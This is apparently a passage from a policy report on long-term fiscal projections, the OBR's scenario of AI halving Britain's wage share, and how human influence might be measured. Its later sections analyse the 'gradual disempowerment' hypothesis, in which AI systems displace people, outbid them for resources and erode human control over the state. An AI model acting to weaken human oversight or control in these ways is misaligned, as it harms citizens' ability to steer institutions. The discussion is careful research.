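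The evidence is strongest for an effect on the accuracy of forecasts for the next few years, which a council can influence directly. The evidence on debt is mixed. None of these studies measures the effect of projections that run decades ahead, so they support long-term reports only indirectly.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's first *Intergenerational Report* came out with the 2002 budget and projected that annual government spending would exceed revenue by 5 per cent of GDP by 2041-42. The 2007 edition put the eventual gap at 3.5 per cent and the 2010 edition at 2.75 per cent. Part of the improvement came from policy and part from better growth and population figures.

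Ministers used the 2002 report to argue for higher prescription charges and tighter rules for disability pensions. The Senate blocked both at first but accepted the higher charges two years later. In 2006 the government set up the Future Fund, an investment fund to help pay the pensions of its own employees. In 2009 a government of the other main party announced that the state pension age would rise from 65 to 67 between 2017 and 2023. The age increase, which it combined with a larger pension, went ahead on schedule. A plan in the 2014 budget to raise the age to 70 never passed the Senate, and the government dropped it in 2018. Australia's record is better than Britain's, with the same pattern of long notice and a single measure to vote on.

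The timetable has been less reliable. In December 2008 the government agreed to publish a report every three years, according to the OECD, but the next ones appeared in 2010, 2015, 2021 and 2023. The 2021 edition missed the law's five-year limit because the government postponed it during the pandemic. The 2015 edition also showed the risk of letting a finance ministry write the report. It compared the previous government's policies unfavourably with the current ones, the opposition called it partisan, and the science broadcaster who had fronted its advertising campaign publicly regretted taking part.

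New Zealand's Treasury has published similar warnings since 2006, but the pension age there has been 65 since 2001. In March 2017, four months after the Treasury's latest statement, Prime Minister Bill English proposed raising it to 67 by 2040. He lost office later that year, and his successors kept the age at 65.

Both countries entered this period with low public debt, and the OECD review cites them as examples of governments that kept their budgets under control without numerical rules. The general health of their public finances should therefore not be credited to the reports. The Australian pension age is much better evidence of the reports' influence, because the warning, the decision and the result can all be traced.

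### What happens if nobody acts

The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) attributes persistent breaches of fiscal rules partly to the lack of correction mechanisms that would oblige a government to return to its limits. Some countries have built such mechanisms into their pension systems. The OECD review calls a trigger "hard" if it changes taxes or benefits by itself and "soft" if it only requires a report, a proposal or a debate. The table lists seven American and foreign examples. The last column matters most because doing nothing is usually the easiest choice for a politician.

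| Device | Number that sets it off | Result if politicians do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden: balancing mechanism | Pension scheme's assets fall below its liabilities | Pensions grow more slowly than average incomes, or fall |
| Germany: sustainability factor | Number of pensioners per contributor changes | The annual pension rise becomes smaller or larger |
| Canada: pension plan default | Contribution rate needed over 75 years exceeds 9.9 per cent | Contributions rise and pensions freeze |
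| Denmark: pension age link | Life expectancy at 60 rises | Pension age stays the same, because Parliament must vote |
| US: Medicare funding warning | General taxation due to pay over 45 per cent of costs | Nothing |
| US: Independent Payment Advisory Board | Projected spending per patient grows faster than a target | Savings take effect |
| US: Social Security trust fund | Reserves run out | Benefits fall to match revenue |

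### Sweden's balancing mechanism

In the Swedish state pension, each worker's contributions build up in a notional account that grows in line with average incomes. Most of the money goes straight to current pensioners, and a buffer fund holds the rest. Each year the pensions agency calculates:

balance ratio = (value of future contributions + buffer fund) / pensions owed

The value of future contributions is this year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying in and drawing out, about 30 years. If the ratio is below 1, the agency multiplies the normal growth factor for accounts and pensions by it. For example, if average incomes rise by 3 per cent and the ratio is 0.98, accounts are multiplied by 1.03 × 0.98, so they grow by about 0.9 per cent. Pensions already in payment always rise by 1.6 points less than accounts, so they would fall by about 0.7 per cent.

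The calculation uses current data rather than forecasts of growth or births. It is therefore a cruder guide to the future than a fifty-year projection, but ministers cannot improve the result by pressing for a more optimistic assumption.

The financial crisis of 2008 reduced the buffer fund, and the ratio fell to 0.967. Before any cut took effect, Parliament changed the law to use a three-year average of the fund's value, which raised the ratio to 0.983 and roughly halved the first adjustment. Pensions still fell in cash terms, by 3.0 per cent in 2010, 4.3 per cent in 2011 and 2.7 per cent in 2014. Parliament cut income tax for pensioners in the same period, so the rest of the budget covered part of the loss. By 2018 the scheme had recovered enough for pensions to return to the path they would have followed without the mechanism, but pensioners did not get back what they had lost in between.

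Parliament has since softened the rule again, so that only a third of any shortfall feeds through in a single year, but it has never switched the mechanism off. One likely reason is that five parties, from both sides of Swedish politics, negotiated the pension reform together, so none of them could easily campaign against its results.

### Germany's sustainability factor

Germany normally raises pensions each year roughly in line with wages. Since 2005 it has also multiplied the increase by a sustainability factor:

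factor = 1 + 0.25 × (1 − pensioners per contributor last year / pensioners per contributor the year before)

If the number of pensioners per contributor rises by 2 per cent, the factor is 0.995, and a pension rise of 3 per cent becomes about 2.5 per cent. Pensioners therefore bear a quarter of the change, and contributors and taxpayers pay for the rest. In several years the factor instead made pensions rise slightly faster, because growing employment raised the number of contributors.

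The German government's 2008 sustainability report, which the OECD review describes, estimated that the factor and the 2007 law raising the pension age to 67 together reduced the long-term fiscal gap from 3.6 to 2.4 per cent of GDP on unfavourable assumptions, and from 1.2 per cent to zero on favourable ones. The improvement of 1.2 per cent of GDP in each case is much larger than the contribution of Britain's mileage charge.

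German politicians accepted the formula only while its effects were small. The government suspended another part of the pension formula in 2008 and 2009 to allow a larger increase. In 2010 the full calculation would have cut pensions, but a guarantee against cash cuts prevented this, and the government recovered the difference through smaller increases later. In 2018 Parliament guaranteed that a standard pension would not fall below 48 per cent of average earnings before 2025, and in December 2025 it extended the guarantee to 2031. The factor would have reduced pensions most in these years, because the generation born in the 1950s and 1960s is retiring. The federal budget pays for the guarantee.

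This history shows a weakness in long-term projections, which assume unchanged policy. A watchdog therefore counts an automatic rule as if it will operate for decades, so projected debt falls as soon as Parliament passes the rule. The German improvement of 1.2 per cent of GDP depended on the rule staying in force, but later governments did not leave it alone.

### Denmark's pension age and Canada's default

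In 2006 a broad group of Danish parties agreed to link the pension age to life expectancy. The aim is for people to draw the state pension for an average of about 14½ years. Every five years the government calculates:

pension age = 60 + remaining life expectancy at 60 + 0.6 − 14.5

The extra 0.6 allows for people living longer by the time the new age applies. If life expectancy at 60 were another 24.1 years, the formula would give an age of 70.2, which rounds to 70. The age can rise by at most one year at a time, and people get 15 years' notice.

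The Danish rule is only partly automatic, because Parliament has to approve each increase. In 2015 it approved a pension age of 68 from 2030, in 2020 it approved 69 from 2035, and in May 2025 it approved 70 from 2040, by 81 votes to 21. Politicians have made some exceptions, including an early pension for people who started work young. Mette Frederiksen, then prime minister, said in 2024 that her party would not support automatic increases beyond 70. The rule has lasted longer than Germany's without a serious override, but the next vote is likely to be its hardest test.

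The European Commission's favourable long-term figures for Denmark depend partly on the pension age continuing to rise. A model in the OECD's *The long game* gives some idea of how much this can matter. In the median member country, keeping services and debt at their current levels would add nearly 8 per cent of GDP to fiscal pressure between 2021 and 2060. Increasing employment, ending early retirement and raising the pension age by two-thirds of the gain in life expectancy could together halve that increase. Denmark's formula raises the pension age by the whole gain, apart from rounding and the one-year limit.

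Canada's rule is the only one of the four foreign examples that acts directly on a long-term projection. Actuaries estimate the constant contribution rate that would sustain the Canada Pension Plan for 75 years. If this is above 9.9 per cent of earnings, the federal and provincial governments must agree on a response. If they fail, contributions rise by half the excess, at no more than 0.2 points a year, and a three-year freeze on pensions covers the rest. With a required rate of 10.5 per cent, for example, contributions would eventually rise by 0.3 points.

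The Canadian default has never taken effect, because the estimated rate has stayed below the limit. It may still have influenced governments, since ministers who know what will happen without an agreement have a reason to reach one. But it offers little evidence about whether politicians would let such a rule take money from people.

### Two American triggers for Medicare

Medicare is the American public health insurance scheme for people over 65. A 2003 law requires its trustees to estimate each year whether general taxation will pay for more than 45 per cent of its costs at any time in the next seven years. If they project that it will in two reports in a row, they issue a Medicare funding warning. The president must then send Congress a bill in response, and the law gives that bill a fast route to a vote.

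The trustees issued the first warning in 2007. President George W. Bush sent a bill in February 2008, and that July the House of Representatives voted to switch off the fast procedure for the rest of that Congress. The trustees repeated the warning every year until 2013 and began again in 2018. President Obama sent no bill, and Congress has never passed a law in response to a warning. The British duty to reply has at least produced a public document each time. The Medicare duty was formally stronger because it required a bill, but there was no consequence for ignoring it.

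The Independent Payment Advisory Board, which Congress created in the 2010 health reform, was meant to have much more power. If the chief actuary projected that Medicare spending per patient would grow faster than a target, the board would have to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress passed equivalent savings of its own. The law barred the board from rationing care, raising premiums or cutting benefits, so most of the savings would have come from payments to doctors, insurers and drug companies.

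No president ever nominated a member to the board. Spending growth also stayed below the target every year, so the trigger never operated. Opponents said the board would take decisions about health care away from elected politicians, and some Democrats joined Republicans in opposing it. Congress abolished the board in February 2018 as part of a larger budget deal, but has left the soft trigger in place because it has no effect.

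### The Social Security deadline

Social Security may pay benefits only from its trust funds, so the projected date when the reserves run out is a legal deadline, though nobody designed it to force reform.

The threat of a shortfall led to reform in 1983. Social Security's main trust fund had begun borrowing from other federal trust funds in late 1982 and would have been unable to pay full benefits on time from July 1983. A commission led by Alan Greenspan, later head of the Federal Reserve, reported in January, and President Reagan signed a reform in April. It delayed the annual increase in benefits by six months, taxed part of the benefits of better-off pensioners and brought forward planned rises in payroll tax.

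In 1983 Congress also passed a gradual increase in the pension age from 65 to 67. It began to affect new pensioners only in 2000, and people born in 1960 will be the first to wait until 67, which they reach in 2027. Few fifty-year reports have led to a measure like this. Congress was responding to a crisis only three months away, which gave it the chance to pass a change that would take full effect 44 years later.

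The actuaries then judged the scheme to be in balance for 75 years, but wages subject to payroll tax have since grown more slowly than they expected. Official estimates in 2025 projected that the retirement fund would run out in late 2032 or 2033, and that year's tax act made the date slightly earlier. Senators elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, so they may have to vote on how to avoid the resulting cut in benefits.

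The projected date for Social Security's retirement trust fund to run out has stayed within a few years of 2033 for more than a decade, and Congress has passed no reform comparable to that of 1983. It no longer has some of the options it had then, since raising the pension age with long notice would save almost nothing by 2033. It would be easier for Congress to borrow the money for the missing benefits, as it has done since 2008 for the federal highway fund. The fuel tax paid into that fund no longer covers its spending. Congress has repeatedly made up the difference from the general budget, with more than $250 billion in total, instead of raising the tax, which has not changed since 1993.

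## The OBR's scenario for AI and labour income

Fuel taxes are a shrinking source of revenue in both Britain and the United States, but both governments rely far more on taxing people's work. In Britain, income tax and National Insurance raise about 18½ per cent of GDP, close to half of all tax. That revenue would be at risk if employers replaced a large share of their workers with AI, and the OBR's July 2026 report has a short box on what might follow. The OBR wrote it as an exercise about tax receipts, but its figures also show how far the British state depends on its citizens' work, a dependence that some researchers think helps keep governments answerable to the public.

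### Halving the share of wages

An effective tax rate is the tax paid on a type of income divided by that income. Over the projection, the OBR puts the average effective rate at 46 per cent for wages and salaries and 27 per cent for profits. In its baseline, wages and salaries stay at 40 per cent of GDP. In the alternative, GDP is the same, but wages and salaries fall to 20 per cent of it between 2030-31 and 2075-76 and profits rise by the same amount. The table shows how to calculate the result for the final year.

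| Share of GDP, 2075-76 | Baseline | Reduced labour share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Tax on wages and salaries, at 46% | 18.4 | 9.2 | −9.2 |
| Tax on the extra profits, at 27% | 0 | 5.4 | +5.4 |
| All other taxes | 19.6 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Total tax | 38 | 34.2 | −3.8 |

This matches the OBR's own figures, in which tax falls below 35 per cent of GDP, nearly 4 points below the baseline. The loss is about the same size as the projected rise in state pension spending. Taxes on work would provide 27 per cent of all tax instead of 48 per cent.

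The OBR does not calculate the effect of the loss on debt. If the loss grew by the same amount every year, it would add about 95 percentage points to the debt ratio in 2075-76, based on the debt equation with the OBR's average interest and growth rates. The fiscal gap would rise by about 1.9 per cent of GDP, from the present estimate of 3.8 per cent to about 5.7 per cent.

The 46 per cent rate is surprisingly high for an average. The OBR appears to have divided all income tax and National Insurance by the wage bill, although pensioners, landlords and the self-employed also pay income tax. Elsewhere in the report, the OBR gives an average income tax rate of 21 per cent and income tax receipts of 12 per cent of GDP, which together imply taxable income of about 57 per cent of GDP. Wages are only 40 points of that. If the tax on the other 17 points were unaffected, the rate on wages would be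 about 37 per cent, and halving the wage share would cost about 2 per cent of GDP instead of 3.8. The cost is probably between these two figures, because many pensions depend on past or current wages and would eventually shrink as well.

### Whether labour's share will fall

The OBR takes its account of how AI could affect wages from the economist Daron Acemoglu. AI may substitute for workers in a task, in which case most of the income from the task goes to whoever owns the AI. Wages can still rise, but labour's share of GDP would tend to fall. AI may instead complement workers by making them more productive. This raises both their pay and the return on capital, so the labour share could rise or fall. AI may also create new tasks, which raise the labour share if they need a lot of human work. The OBR estimates that over the next ten years AI could substitute for about 10 per cent of the British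 workforce and complement a further 30 per cent.

In the simulations from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share dips while automation spreads, then recovers to between about 40 and 67 per cent, depending on how strongly new tasks replace the lost ones. That strength is an assumption of the model, so the simulations cannot show which level is likely.

The OBR's best evidence for its baseline is that Britain's labour share, which includes employers' social contributions and the income of the self-employed as well as wages and salaries, has stayed at around 55 per cent of GDP since the mid-1980s. Over those 40 years, the spread of computers and the internet destroyed many jobs without much effect on the overall share. The OBR also says AI could be different because earlier technologies mostly automated work that was already heavily mechanised. It places its scenario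 in which the wage share halves at the upper end of the published scenarios. The 40 years of stability are a good reason for the OBR's choice of baseline, but they include only one comparable technology.

### What faster growth would change

Both scenarios assume the same GDP, which isolates the effect of moving income from wages to profits. This is the least realistic assumption, since firms that replaced workers on this scale would presumably produce more. If GDP in 2075-76 were 11 per cent higher, a tax take of 34.2 per cent of GDP would raise as much money as 38 per cent does in the baseline. That would require only about 0.23 percentage points of extra growth a year. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, within a range from less than 0.1 to 0.8.

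However, the same amount of money would buy fewer public services in a richer economy, because the Baumol effect would raise their cost. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the 27 EU countries. In its main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 per cent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and output grows by 12 per cent. If public services grow as fast as people want them to, the primary deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of value added (roughly GDP). Nearly all the increase comes from the shift of income towards capital, which these countries tax more lightly than labour. The rising relative cost of public services adds less than 0.1 percentage points.

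If governments instead hold public services fixed in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent of value added. They could let services grow by 7.3 per cent without adding to fiscal pressure, but people would want 11.3 per cent. Even a freeze does not help if foreigners own the new capital, because much of the income is then not subject to national taxes. The model compares two states of the economy and leaves out the transition between them, including any unemployment.

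Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, reach a more favourable result for the United States. In their most extreme scenario, AI adds 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, GDP is 35 per cent higher after thirty years, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Federal debt ends up 49 per cent of GDP below the CBO's projection of 175 per cent. If workers in that richest fifth shared the gains, debt would be 94 per cent of GDP below the projection, because the tax rate on the extra income would be about 26 per cent instead of 15.

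Debt falls mainly because federal spending grows more slowly than the economy. In a milder scenario with gains for everyone, lower spending as a share of GDP explains 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction. Dynan and colleagues doubt that this would last, since Congress has kept most spending outside the big benefit programmes roughly constant as a share of GDP for decades. The OBR's higher productivity scenario relies on similar spending restraint, and halving the wage share would cancel most of the 120-point reduction in debt in that scenario.

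### Little from the CBO

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does not appear to have published a counterpart to the OBR's scenario. Its projections include 0.1 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth from AI over the coming decade, according to Dynan and colleagues, but it has not given a figure for later years. Its December 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget*, gave an overview of how AI could affect taxes and spending, and concluded that the direction, size and timing of the effects were all uncertain. The House Budget Committee (2024), which had commissioned the report, described the analysis as qualitative.

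A number would be useful, because the federal government depends more on taxing work than Britain does, partly because it has no equivalent of VAT. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025) estimates that labour provides 84 per cent of federal revenue. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO and one of the three economists behind the American scenarios, told The Center Square, a news service, that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with the subject.

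### Faster and deeper losses

Some researchers expect the problem to arrive much sooner than in the OBR's scenario. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate an average OECD member over ten years in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, written for the Windfall Trust, a non-profit whose work the OBR cites. Total tax revenue over the decade is roughly flat in the most favourable of their six scenarios and falls by up to 15 per cent in the least favourable. Including the cost of support for displaced workers, the net loss is as much as 28 per cent. In the OBR's scenario, tax takes 45 years to fall to 10 per cent below the baseline.

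The larger losses come partly from two effects that the OBR mentions but leaves out of its calculations. Profits may go to AI companies based abroad, where the government cannot tax them, and some gains may reach consumers as cheaper or free services that produce no taxable income. Both are plausible for a country that imports most of its AI. Ieong and colleagues present the results as illustrations and let users change the assumptions, so the 28 per cent figure is not a forecast.

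Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, go further and ask what happens as the labour share approaches zero. They calculate the most that any tax on labour could raise:

maximum labour tax revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their pay after tax. With ε at 0.5, maximum revenue is about 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, 18 per cent when it is 20 per cent, and 5 per cent when it is 5 per cent. Revenue could still grow in money terms if output grew fast enough.

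Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend moving first to taxes on consumption. If AI systems later used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, governments would have to tax AI capital. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 per cent.

The OBR's scenario leaves existing tax rates unchanged, but history suggests that governments would change them. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that earlier economic changes led to modern income taxes and VAT, sometimes belatedly. Arun Advani of Warwick University noted in the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* that AI could also raise wages and consumption and make public services cheaper to run, if it makes workers more productive instead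 of replacing them.

### Taxation and accountability

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about what happens if governments do find new sources of revenue. They hypothesise that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation in the economy, culture and the state. In their view, governments need citizens to earn taxable incomes and to staff offices and armies, so they have a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content, whatever the constitution requires. A government that could tax AI companies and use AI for its own work would need its citizens less, and so would have less reason to answer to them.

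On this argument, some remedies for the fiscal problem would make the political problem worse. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) identify both shrinking tax bases and disempowered citizens as risks of very capable AI, and propose a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. This tax could repair the public finances, but it would not restore the government's need for people's work.

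Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on labour income and existing wealth. Once labour income has gone, only the tax on wealth is left. People living on state payments would still pay VAT, but with money the state had given them. A table of receipts could therefore show heavy dependence on consumers when the real source of the revenue was the owners of capital.

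Governments that rely on oil and mineral revenue offer a partial test, since they can raise a lot of money without taxing people much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil and mineral exports were less democratic. One reason seemed to be that their governments taxed lightly and spent freely.

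Such comparisons can mislead, because many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing resource income to make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to harm democracy in the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the effect on democracy depends on whether the state itself captures the income, as it would with a successful tax on AI.

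Oil seems to do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, but it is a weak test because it still taxes its people heavily. Alaska is a better test because it abolished its state income tax in 1980 and pays residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut that dividend by about half, and the cut hurt him politically until he dropped his re-election campaign in 2018. Alaskans evidently hold politicians to account as recipients of public money, though they also live under federal courts and pay federal taxes.

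An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo provides more direct evidence that paying tax makes people demand more from government. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a campaign to collect property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of the city of Kananga. Residents of those neighbourhoods became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit an evaluation of the local government. The state had barely collected taxes in Kananga before, so the result may not carry over to countries where people are used to paying them.

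One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that laws and elections bind governments whether or not they need people's taxes, and the treatment of British pensioners supports this. People over 70 receive far more from the state than they pay in, yet governments have kept the triple lock and largely reversed the cut to winter fuel payments. Pensioners' votes protect them better than their taxes could. But pensioners are a minority whom workers support, and many people think pensioners earned the pension by working. Dynan and colleagues say people see Social Security the same way. Nobody knows whether voters or ministers would be as generous to a majority who had never had the chance to work.

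Elections also depend on officials, judges and soldiers who refuse to carry out illegal orders. Oil money has never removed a government's need for people in these roles, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could. Tax figures would not show that change. On tax alone, Britain would still be far from an oil state in the OBR's scenario, because work would provide over a quarter of all tax in 2075-76, while oil has typically paid for most of the Kuwaiti government's spending.

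## Measuring human influence so that a trend can be projected

Tax figures cannot show whether people still make the state's decisions. Anyone reporting on that would first have to define what to measure, and would then need other figures.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats the state's need for its citizens' work as one case of a wider dependence on people. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, people lose both forms of influence, because a strike does not stop a company that runs without staff and a consumer who earns no wage has little to spend.

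The loss could then reinforce itself. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A company that has grown rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, so people lose influence over politics and culture as well as the economy. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere, because a state that supports people who have lost their wages gains power over them. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential catastrophe. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people, because firms and ministries adopt AI when their rivals do, and those that refuse fall behind.

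In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, because economic growth, crime figures and public services could all look good while it happened.

### Objections to the mechanism

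Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedbacks that make matters worse, whereas societies also push back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects similar conflicts between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ. Trends may therefore branch, reverse or break off suddenly. Predictions can also change the outcome, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank.

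The criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural resistance, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI would fall behind other countries. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The two sides disagree about how long resistance would last, and the historical examples are too few and too different to settle it.

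His objection weakens a forecast more than a projection. The OBR deliberately leaves political reactions out of its baseline, and a projection of human influence could do the same, showing how far influence would fall if nobody resisted. But the OBR can estimate roughly how large a tax rise would stabilise debt, whereas nobody can yet estimate how much regulation or protest would offset a given loss of influence.

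A more basic difficulty is that the hypothesis has no formal definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a framework that would supply one, and finds that no such framework exists even for military systems alone. The paper suggests that, as the concept becomes clearer, methods like those used in long-running studies might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects. It also warns that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to notice in time.

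### Proposed measures and who holds the data

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems. For the economy, they suggest tracking the labour share, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is distributed between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.

Only the labour share has a long official series. Using an international data set, Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent of GDP in the United States and say it has been stable for over a century. The OBR's equivalent for Britain is about 55 per cent. National accounts have no line for AI; they record a chatbot subscription as a purchased service and a data centre as investment. Companies keep records of their decisions and spending, but no public series appears to draw on them.

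The cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. Researchers can run detection software on samples of web pages, though the software makes mistakes. They can also survey people about AI companions, but the conversations belong to the companies that run the services. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for patterns of disempowerment in real use of language models, but outsiders cannot repeat this research without a company's cooperation.

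For politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation (as a rough guide to whether people can understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms work. The words in a law are easy to count. American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and British departments publish records of some algorithmic tools, but both leave out most security work, where human discretion may matter most. Election turnout is recorded, but experts have to judge whether votes still change policy.

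Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact was struggling to keep pace with the technology.

### What made debt reportable

Four features of public debt make a fifty-year projection possible. It is measured in a single unit, so a pound borrowed for a hospital adds as much to it as a pound borrowed for a warship. Official statisticians follow agreed international rules on what counts as debt, and ministers cannot overrule them. An equation links each year's borrowing to the total. Some of the main drivers of debt are predictable, above all the ages of people already alive.

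Debt does not meet these conditions perfectly. Student loans complicate the link between the deficit and total debt, and the government has changed which measure of debt it uses. Governments had to build the accounts, and official estimates of national income date only from the 1930s and 1940s. A measure that fails the second condition today might pass it after decades of work. The table gives a judgement on each proposed measure.

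| Proposed measure | One unit | Agreed accounts | Yearly flows add to a stock | Predictable drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| AI share of GDP | Yes | No | No | A few years ahead |
| Major corporate decisions made by AI | No | No | No | No |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
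| Content made mainly by people | Partly | No | No | No |
| Relationships between people and AI | Partly | No | In principle | No |
| Complexity of legislation | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI in law, policy and security | No | Partly | In principle | No |
| Working of democratic mechanisms | No | Partly | No | No |

The labour share has the best data, but it lacks an equation linking one year's value to the next because it is a ratio of two yearly flows, labour income and national income. A deficit this year makes next year's debt larger whatever else happens, whereas a low labour share this year does not by itself lower next year's. The Office for Budget Responsibility could therefore project debt but had to assume the halving of wages in its AI scenario.

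The complexity of legislation is surprisingly easy to project. The number of words in force equals last year's number plus the words new laws add minus the words repealed, so one could project it much as the OBR projects debt. But statute books were growing long before AI, so a longer one would be poor evidence that AI had weakened anyone's influence.

The last column is the hardest to fill. AI capabilities are an obvious driver, but Stanford HAI notes that tests meant to challenge AI systems for years now saturate within months, so a series based on one test soon stops being informative. The driver most like population ageing in fiscal projections may be the ageing of an employer's experienced staff, since the employer knows how old they are and roughly when they will retire.

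### Whether delegation is a loss

Most of the proposed measures count how much people have handed over to AI, on the assumption that handing something over reduces their influence. In 1998, for example, Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. A count of delegated decisions would show this as a loss of influence, although Parliament could take the power back by passing another law.

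Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. They define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and of any realistic way to restore it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. It adds that people can lose this capacity through many local delegations, each of which may be sensible on its own. For example, a ministry may be able to replace one AI supplier quite easily, but not if every other ministry has let its own experts go and there is nobody left to hire.

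*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes disempowerment from deference and treats it as more than a loss of agency. It raises the case of teams of people and AI whose output expresses values at odds with those of human-only teams. If the mixed teams were also more efficient, they would win the work, and the economy could drift from human values even while people remained employed. Counting jobs or human signatures on decisions would not detect this drift.

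A measure of total human influence can also hide changes in who has it. An owner who directs thousands of AI agents may have far more power than before, while the workers those agents replaced have less. So even if the total eases fears of a handover to machines, it should not reassure someone who cares about democracy.

These disputes affect which figures to choose. If the worry is that people could not take decisions back from AI, the number of people still able to make them is a better measure than the share of decisions AI makes now. That number is also a stock, which makes it easier to project.

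### A worked example

The agency in this example and all its figures are invented. It decides benefit claims with the help of an AI system, and 1,000 of its staff could decide a claim properly without it. Each year 10 per cent of them leave, and the agency trains 40 replacements, so:

able staff next year = 0.9 × able staff this year + 40

The number falls to 940 after one year, 886 after two, 719 after six and 687 after seven. It eventually settles at 400, where 40 people leave and 40 join each year. Suppose the agency decides it needs at least 700 to run the service if the AI system fails or ministers want to replace it. The table compares present training with two ways of having 700 able staff after twenty years.

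| Year | 40 trained a year | About 66 a year from the start | 40 a year, then about 95 from year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 754 | 860 | 754 |
| 7 | 687 | 822 | 687 |
| 10 | 609 | 778 | 609 |
| 15 | 524 | 729 | 524 |
| 20 | 473 | 700 | 700 |

The fiscal gap formula gives the same training figures if F is 0.9. Training one extra person a year for twenty years adds only 8.78 people to the final number, because many leave before the end. The projected shortfall is 227, so the agency needs 227 / 8.78, or about 26 trainees a year on top of the 40. If it waits fifteen years, each extra annual place adds only 4.10 people, so it needs about 55 extra trainees a year.

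Delay reduces the total amount of training, from about 1,320 people over twenty years under the early plan to about 1,080 under the late plan. By contrast, delay in closing Britain's fiscal gap slightly raises the total adjustment needed, because debt gathers interest, whereas the agency loses training as people leave. The fiscal argument for early action therefore gives the wrong estimate of the training bill. The danger of waiting is that the agency has fewer than 700 able staff from the seventh year to the nineteenth and cannot cope if the system fails in those years.

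The choice of end date causes the same problem as it does for the British fiscal gap. With 66 trainees a year, the number is still falling in year 20 and drops below 700 in year 21. Keeping the number at 700 permanently takes 70 trainees a year.

The example leaves out a good deal. People who rarely decide cases alone will forget how, so the rate of loss would probably rise as the AI system took on more work. If it were 12 per cent instead of 10, the number would fall below 700 in the fifth year, and the agency would need to train about 81 people a year from the start. The late plan also assumes that 524 experienced people can train 95 newcomers a year, whereas 1,000 would have had to train only 66 a year at the start. And 700 people might be far too few if the AI system had allowed the agency to take on twice as many claims.

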